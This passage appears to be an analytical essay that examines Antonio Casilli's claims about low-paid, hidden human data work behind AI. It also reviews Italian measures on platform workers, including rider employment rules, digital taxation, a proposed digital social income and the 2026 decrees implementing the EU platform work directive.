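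The first claim has good support. The 2020 quarantine tested it by accident, when Facebook's moderators in Spain and Ireland stopped working. Casilli says Facebook had to admit that this was why it had trouble with false news. In *Il Turco Digitale*, Mandrone (2026) finds that people still do many tasks. They label pedestrians in street scenes and tumours in X-rays, moderate posts whose sarcasm the software misses, and take over remotely when a driverless car or a customer-service system meets a situation it can't handle.

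But machines are also doing more of this work. Mandrone, writing for the economics site lavoce.info, cites a study of GitHub Copilot's coding agent in which 87% of queries over one week came from another agent instead of a person. He calls this the production of data by means of data, after a book title by the economist Piero Sraffa. The percentage measures who sends requests to one programming tool, not how much of the data used to train AI comes from machines or how often a person checks that data afterwards.

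Mechanical Turk is a more relevant case, and an awkward one for Casilli, who has used it as his standard example since before the book. Amazon announced that it would close the site permanently on 30 September 2026. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the site's workers were already using AI to complete their tasks, so clients who thought they were paying for human judgement often got a chatbot's output. Amazon also closed two related services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, to new customers in July, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026).

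The end of Mechanical Turk does not mean the end of data work. Amazon gave no specific reason, but TechSpot (2026) reports that the platform had been losing ground both to AI-based platforms and to newer competitors that specialise in training AI. Some of the work therefore moved, and some probably went to machines. The work that moves may also require more skill, since people must know what a tumour looks like to label one. In *I proletari dell'intelligenza artificiale*, an article on data workers, Casilli said that a few Italian firms specialise in medical images, but that such work does not necessarily pay better.

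### Low pay and secrecy

The best-known figures on pay come from Kenya. In January 2023 *Time* magazine revealed that OpenAI had hired workers there through Sama, a San Francisco contractor, to label text used to make ChatGPT less toxic. They earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, depending on seniority and performance. The most junior received 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $170. Casilli repeats the hourly range in Treccani and gives "less than $2" in *Domani*. The range is well documented, but it covers one contractor's work for one client, so it doesn't show what Kenyan data workers in general earned then, or what they earn in 2026.

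Casilli's fieldwork suggests that others earn even less. Some of the people his team met received a tenth of a cent per action. On Democracy Now! he described a company in Madagascar that paid its workers in rice, sugar and beans and put up a scale at the entrance showing how much food each level of performance would earn.

Italy has data workers too. Antonio Aloisi, a labour lawyer quoted in *I proletari dell'intelligenza artificiale*, had seen Italian advertisements offering 7 to 15 euros an hour. In the same article, Casilli said that his team's research placed Italy third in Europe for this kind of work, after Spain and Portugal, and that many of the workers were immigrants shut out of regular jobs. Teresa Numerico, a philosopher at Roma Tre University, pointed out that companies often train Italian-language systems with Italian speakers in North Africa or Albania instead. The data workers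 behind an Italian product may therefore all be outside the reach of Italian labour inspectors.

Faustine Makira, a Kenyan who used to review violent videos and left with severe anxiety, would not name her employer or its clients in Casilli's documentary because she had signed a confidentiality agreement. She believed she could go to prison for more than ten years if she broke it. Casilli says companies use such agreements to protect unreleased models, to keep workers from coordinating their answers, and to keep the public from noticing the workers. The first two are ordinary business reasons, but agreements made for those reasons isolate workers just as effectively.

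Newer platforms face these complaints too. In October 2026, *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) described a report on Outlier, a platform that recruits people to train AI. The report accuses Outlier of promising flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying people, tracking them and passing their data to third parties without consent. These are accusations, but they match what Casilli's team has been hearing for years. Casilli has documented the second claim better than his others, although "hidden" now describes the individual workers and their clients better than the industry, which Italians have seen on prime-time television.

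### Does this mean that AI spares jobs?

The third claim does not follow from the other two. Suppose a company trains a translation program by paying a hundred people a dollar an hour to label sentences for four hours each, then dismisses ten full-time translators. AI needed human data work, and that work was hidden and badly paid, but the labellers worked 400 hours in total, while the translators would have worked roughly 17,000 hours in the following year alone. If the program needs constant correction, as Casilli expects, the labellers' hours will grow, but we would have to count them to know whether they ever match the hours the translators lost. Either way, the new work may go to people in another country, such as labellers in Antananarivo when the dismissed translators are in Turin.

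Casilli also makes a separate argument based on employment statistics. In March 2020 Leghissa (2020), of the University of Turin, warned on the Nexa mailing list that the pandemic would speed up the loss of jobs to machines. Casilli replied with four pages of *Schiavi del clic*. In them he adapts the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity figures, and says that we see automation destroying work everywhere except in the employment figures. One study he cites covered seventeen countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that industrial robots had no significant effect on total hours worked. A 2016 OECD study put only 9% of jobs at real risk of elimination, although automation would considerably change half of all tasks.

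Casilli also compares South Korea, which had 531 robots for every 10,000 employees and 3.4% unemployment, with Italy, which had 185 robots and 11.9% unemployment. He rightly warns against reading too much into this, because the two countries differ in many other ways. All of this evidence predates ChatGPT, and most of it concerns machines in factories. It was a good reply to people who predicted mass unemployment in the 2010s, but it is not a basis for predicting how systems that write and program will affect office work.

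His example of the cash machine is more useful. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from 100,000 to 400,000 between the end of the twentieth century and the first decade of the twenty-first, yet the number of bank tellers did not fall. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so banks could afford to open more branches, 43% more than in 1990. Tellers spent less time handing out cash and more time advising customers and selling investments. The jobs survived because the banks expanded, and not every business will expand when its costs fall.

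In Treccani, Casilli returned to the example of the cash machine and drew a different lesson from it. He grouped it with the self-service checkout as a technology that redistributes work by getting customers to do for free what employees used to be paid to do. Both lessons may be right. But a supermarket that has its customers do the scanning can cut its cashiers' hours even though the amount of scanning stays the same. As he writes in the book, work and employment are not the same thing. "AI does not abolish work" can therefore be true in his broad sense of "work" even if there are fewer paid jobs.

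In July 2026 the Italian news site il Post gave an article on crowdsourcing platforms a title that contradicts Casilli, *Un caso lampante di AI che hanno sostituito il lavoro umano* (il Post, 2026), or "A clear case of AIs that have replaced human work". Casilli had argued that some tasks escape automation because automation depends on them, but on these platforms AI has begun to take over the tasks that made it possible. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) instead describes the closure of Mechanical Turk, where more than 500,000 people had once signed up, as the story of a company that exploited workers and abandoned them once they no longer suited its business. Both accounts can be true, and in both the workers lose their income from the site.

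Casilli's prediction has better support in programming. In *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*, Bansal (2026) interviewed Dina, a software developer in New York whom Amazon had hired two years earlier to write code. By March 2026 she mostly fixed the code that the company's AI tool produced, or threw it away and started again. Her job changed just as Casilli predicted the nurse's would, with checking taking up more of the work. But this is one person's account, and it doesn't show how many developers Amazon will want once the tool makes fewer mistakes.

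Forecasts don't settle the question for Italy either. *Intelligenza artificiale e lavoro* (Orecchio, 2024) quotes a prediction by researchers at a Politecnico observatory that AI would replace 3.8 million Italian jobs within ten years. Casilli has good reason to distrust such numbers because he has seen earlier forecasts fail, but a bad forecast of job losses is not evidence that jobs are safe. A proper test would compare hiring, dismissals and hours in Italian occupations where AI does a large share of the tasks with those in similar occupations where it does little. It would also need to count data workers' hours, including those worked abroad.

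## What does Casilli propose, and what has Italy done?

Casilli's proposals concern people who already produce value for platforms, so they do not depend on how many jobs AI will eliminate. He wants employee status for workers whom platforms direct but call freelancers, taxes on digital companies, and a digital social income funded from platforms' wealth. Italy has acted mainly on employee status. By December 2026 it had new rules for food couriers and probably for people who do micro-work in Italy, but none for unpaid users or data workers abroad.

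### Employee status

In the *il manifesto* interview of September 2020, Casilli told Ciccarelli that click workers are often in a position of extreme but disguised subordination, which lets companies class them as freelancers. In Italian law, "subordinate" work is ordinary employment under an employer's direction, with paid holidays, sick pay and protection against dismissal. Casilli cited a ruling by France's highest court, which he summarised as holding that every Uber driver is subordinate to the platform and that this is evident as soon as the driver opens the app. He thought California, Spain, France and Italy were getting close to recognising couriers and drivers as employees, though much remained to be done.

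Italian judges had already found a compromise that January. A briefing by the research offices of the two houses of Parliament, Servizio Studi del Senato e della Camera's *Disposizioni urgenti in materia di salario giusto, di incentivi all'occupazione* (2026), traces the case law. In 2018 courts in Turin and Milan refused to treat riders as employees because riders could decide when to log on. In January 2020 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court of appeal, held that the rules for employees apply when a company organises how a self-employed person works, though the person can stay self-employed under the contract. In October 2025 it added that those rules can apply even when the company fixes only the time and place of work. A rider could therefore have an employee's protections without being an employee, but had to sue if the platform disagreed.

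Also in 2020, a Milan court put Uber Eats under an administrator over *caporalato*, the illegal brokering of workers in need, which Italians first associated with farm labour. Casilli told Ciccarelli that the case helped people understand that the new digital labor is rooted in illegal exploitation. The case was a good example for Italian readers, who knew about gangmasters and saw couriers every day. It is less helpful for understanding his other two groups, social media users and people who label data for AI, because Instagram users don't work through gangmasters and the riders were delivering meals. The court's order also applied only to Uber Eats.

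Similar disputes have continued. In August 2026, Milan prosecutors said that Glovo, another delivery platform, should hire its riders, and in September a Turin court ruled that Glovo must pay them while they wait for orders, according to reports linked in Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026).

Employee status suits a courier, who works for an identifiable company at identifiable hours. It is harder to apply to someone who labels images a minute at a time for clients on several websites, and it makes little sense for a person posting holiday photographs, so Casilli needs his other proposals to cover these two groups.

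### Taxing digital companies

Casilli discussed taxation with Giacomini (2020) in *Per limitare l'avidità di dati serve una fiscalità del digitale* ("To limit the greed for data, we need digital taxation"), an hour-long video interview for the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, a Milan foundation concerned with responsible innovation. They recorded it on 13 November 2020, and Casilli listed it on his website, dated 4 December.

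A tax meant to limit greed for data has a different purpose from one meant to raise money. Taxing a company on each batch of personal data it collects gives it a reason to collect less, whereas taxing its profits gives it little. But the more the tax deters collection, the less money it raises, which is a problem if it also has to fund a social income. To fund one reliably, the tax would have to fall on something companies won't give up, such as advertising revenue.

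Italy already had a tax of roughly that kind in 2020, a digital services tax on large companies' revenue from services such as targeted advertising. Of all the Italian measures, it comes closest to addressing users' unpaid activity, because advertisers pay to reach users and to use the data that platforms have about them. But the money goes to the state, and users receive no share.

That December the employers' federation Confindustria took part in a consultation on the tax, held by the Italian revenue agency, Agenzia delle Entrate. It wanted an international agreement or, in the meantime, coordination within the European Union (EU), because it thought digital taxes would not be effective otherwise. Legal scholars still disagree about how far a state can go. *Economia dei dati e imposizione fiscale*, a volume edited by Golia, examines whether taxing data is legal at all, and whether it is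 politically possible at a time of geopolitical friction.

### A digital social income

Casilli described the digital social income to Ciccarelli as a way to take the wealth produced by labour away from platforms and redistribute it to the workers. He counts users as workers, so they would have a claim too. He said the real wealth of digital capitalism is the information that users produce and platforms sell to third parties.

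Casilli rejects the idea of paying people for each click and letting them sell their data to Silicon Valley. He calls this the worst of traps, because billions of people would earn a few cents, like workers in the click farms of Thailand or China. This is consistent with his argument that clicks are labour because click farms pay for them, since a price can show that somebody is working without being fair. Payment per click would also leave each user to deal with Facebook alone, where they would have the least power to ask for more.

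Casilli also objected to the *reddito di cittadinanza* ("citizens' income"), which the Five Star Movement had helped to introduce the year before. Despite its name, only poor households could claim it, and members who could work generally had to look for a job and accept suitable offers. Casilli called this a "workfare" version of the idea, meaning a benefit that people must earn by working or seeking work. In his theory, people already produce wealth whenever they use a platform, so the state has no reason to make them prove that they are willing to work before they receive some of it. Giorgia Meloni's government abolished the scheme from January 2024 and replaced it with narrower benefits, moving Italian policy further from what he wants.

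Casilli connects the digital social income with the older, political meaning of "platform". By his account, the Diggers, who began farming common land in 1649, understood a platform as a natural law that would replace private property and wage labour with shared government of the commons. People still use the word in a political sense when they talk about a party's platform. Casilli thinks that digital capitalism has turned the platform into a means of alienation but that its history shows a way out of exploitation.

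The comparison with common land is more useful than the word's old meaning, which doesn't establish who should be paid. A villager could claim a share of the common without proving how much of the grass was hers. If data are a commons too, everyone can receive the same amount, and nobody has to measure what each user has contributed. This is the best answer to the measurement problem that Casilli's position allows, though he didn't state it in the interview. He also didn't say which companies would pay, how much, or who would qualify.

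If a levy on platforms raised one billion euros a year, each of Italy's roughly fifty million adults would receive twenty euros a year. Paying each of them a hundred euros a month would require sixty billion a year. Restricting the income to couriers and micro-workers would make the payments large enough to be useful, but it would exclude the users whose information Casilli calls the real wealth of the system.

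It is also unclear which country's workers would benefit. If Italy collected the levy and paid it to its own residents, a student in Milan would receive money for her Instagram posts, while a woman in Antananarivo who labels photographs all day would receive nothing, even though her claim is at least as good by Casilli's account. Paying her would take an international fund or an agreement with Madagascar, and Casilli discussed neither with Ciccarelli.

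### The parliamentary inquiry

The labour committee of the Chamber of Deputies began an inquiry into AI and work, especially generative AI, in September 2023. It finished its hearings in June 2024 and approved the final document, *Indagine conoscitiva sul rapporto tra intelligenza artificiale e mondo del lavoro* (Camera dei deputati, 2025), on 19 March 2025. The committee wanted to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of bringing AI into Italian companies. It therefore started with the people who would use AI at work or lose work to it, whereas Casilli starts with the people whose work makes AI function.

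The committee heard Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and IBM, as well as four trade union confederations and many professors, lawyers and trade associations. Casilli is not on the list of witnesses. The labour minister, Marina Calderone, told the committee that it was better to talk about "changes" and training than to produce tallies of jobs gained and lost, which were often alarmist. Among those who did give figures, the consultancy Accenture predicted about 2.5 million new Italian jobs over ten years, while Assocontact, which represents call centres, expected generative AI to make at least 30% of call centre workers redundant.

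Assocontact also warned of the "Uberisation" of call centres. It said that generative AI and cloud services let companies move the work to any country with cheaper labour and weaker laws. Casilli says much the same about data work, but this doesn't show that Assocontact took the idea from him, since call-centre companies had good reason to notice foreign competition themselves.

The same caution applies to the unions. NIdiL CGIL's *Dossier Rider 2025* (2025) describes riders as formally self-employed people whom algorithms in fact organise and direct, a description that would fit easily into *Schiavi del clic*. But NIdiL, the CGIL confederation's union for temporary and atypical workers, has followed platform workers since 2017, three years before the book's Italian edition came out. Casilli's documented contact with trade unionists is limited to the Bologna conference of the International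 Network on Digital Labor, a network he co-founded.

### What the new laws cover

The inquiry itself gave nobody any new rights. The table shows whom the court order and the later laws protect.

| Measure | Riders | Micro-workers in Italy | Unpaid users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration of Uber Eats, 2020 | Yes, at one company | No | No |
| AI law, 2025 | General principles only | General principles only | No |
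| Decree-law 62, 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Legislative decree 208, 2026 | Yes | Probably | No |

The AI law is law 132 of 23 September 2025. The committee's document describes the bill's provisions on work while it was still before the Senate. Employers could use AI to improve working conditions, protect workers' health and raise productivity, as long as they respected dignity, privacy and equal treatment. An observatory would monitor the labour market, and professionals such as lawyers would have to tell clients when they used AI. The provisions the committee describes are for people who work with AI or under its supervision, not for those who produce its data.

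The platform rules are more specific. On 30 April 2026 the government issued decree-law 62, an emergency measure that lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within sixty days. Barbieri (2026), a professor of labour law at the University of Bari, told the Chamber's labour committee that the decree had three main parts: incentives for hiring, a definition of the "fair wage", and measures against "digital caporalato" that implemented EU Directive 2024/2831. The directive requires member states to presume that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate direction and control, and leaves it to the platform to prove otherwise.

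Union and employer critics thought the decree implemented too little of the directive. CGIL (2026) called the part on platforms incomplete because it ignored intermediaries, and inadequate against illegal brokering, which it was meant to target. Confetra (2026), which represents transport and logistics companies, objected that the decree kept mentioning digital platforms without defining them.

Parliament converted the decree into law through Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 25 giugno 2026, n. 112* (2026) but narrowed the part on platforms. The heading of the original article on employment status referred to people who get work through digital platforms, which could have included someone labelling images at home. A new article, 11-bis, restricts the whole chapter to self-employed riders who deliver goods in towns by bicycle or motor vehicle.

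Parliament also rewrote the test for employment. According to the Servizio Studi del Senato e della Camera, the government's version presumed employment from signs of control *or* direction, and listed relevant powers, such as rating workers, limiting their access to work and setting their pay unilaterally. The final version requires facts indicating powers of direction *and* control, including any that a platform exercises through automated systems. This follows the directive more closely, but a strict judge could require more evidence from a rider. The Democratic Party voted against the law partly because it found the wording generic and unclear about when a worker is an employee (*DL Lavoro favorisce contratti pirata e precarietà*).

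The practical duties in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato del decreto-legge 30 aprile 2026, n. 62* (2026) are easier to enforce. Platforms must keep records of log-ins, assignments, refusals, times and payments for at least five years, and show them to riders and inspectors. They must also explain how their software assigns work and sets pay. If the software suspends a rider's account, the rider can ask for a reason and for a person to review the decision.

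Other rules are meant to stop people from working under borrowed names, which gangmasters can exploit by renting out accounts. The law allows one account per tax code and forbids people to hand theirs over. Anyone who gives an account away or uses somebody else's faces a fine of 800 to 1,200 euros, and a platform that breaks the one-account rule faces a fine of 1,000 to 1,500 euros. A migrant who rents an account because he can't get his own may therefore risk almost as large a fine as the platform.

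Micro-workers had to wait for legislative decree 208, which implements the whole directive and took effect on 2 December 2026. NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme digitali regolate dalla contrattazione collettiva* reports that the government gave final approval on 28 October, and that the main change since the July draft was a new article promoting collective bargaining. That draft, Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), covered platforms based anywhere in the world if they use automated systems to organise paid work done in Italy, including online work. Someone in Bari who labels X-rays for an American platform would fit that description.

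The draft excluded platforms that only help service providers reach customers without organising their work. The operator of a micro-work site may well claim this exemption, and a judge would then have to decide whether the site only connects workers with customers or, as Casilli would argue, manages their work. The draft applied only to paid work, so it would not help unpaid users, such as people who pick out traffic lights for reCAPTCHA.

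According to Sky TG24, the final decree lets only a human decide to close a worker's account. A decision by software alone is void, although software may block an account for up to 72 hours for security reasons, such as preventing fraud. Fines run from 3,000 to 10,000 euros, and can reach 60,000 when a violation involves a matter such as pay or dismissal and affects at least fifty workers. A multinational can easily afford these fines, so the presumption of employment is a greater threat, since it can make the company liable for wages and contributions.

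### Data workers abroad

None of these laws applies to the people in Nairobi or Antananarivo who prepare data for AI companies. The directive covers work done in the EU, and the Italian draft covered work done in Italy. Within Italy, the draft dealt with subcontracting by giving people hired through an intermediary the same protection as people hired by the platform itself.

Suppose a hospital software company in Milan buys labelled X-rays through a platform whose subcontractor employs one person in Turin and another in Nairobi. The worker in Turin can demand an explanation of how the platform's software sets her pay, even though she works for a subcontractor. Her colleague in Nairobi may label X-rays from the same batch but has no such right against the platform. This difference gives the company a reason to send more of the work to Nairobi. To remove that reason, Italy would have to set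 conditions for the data that companies buy, wherever people produce it.
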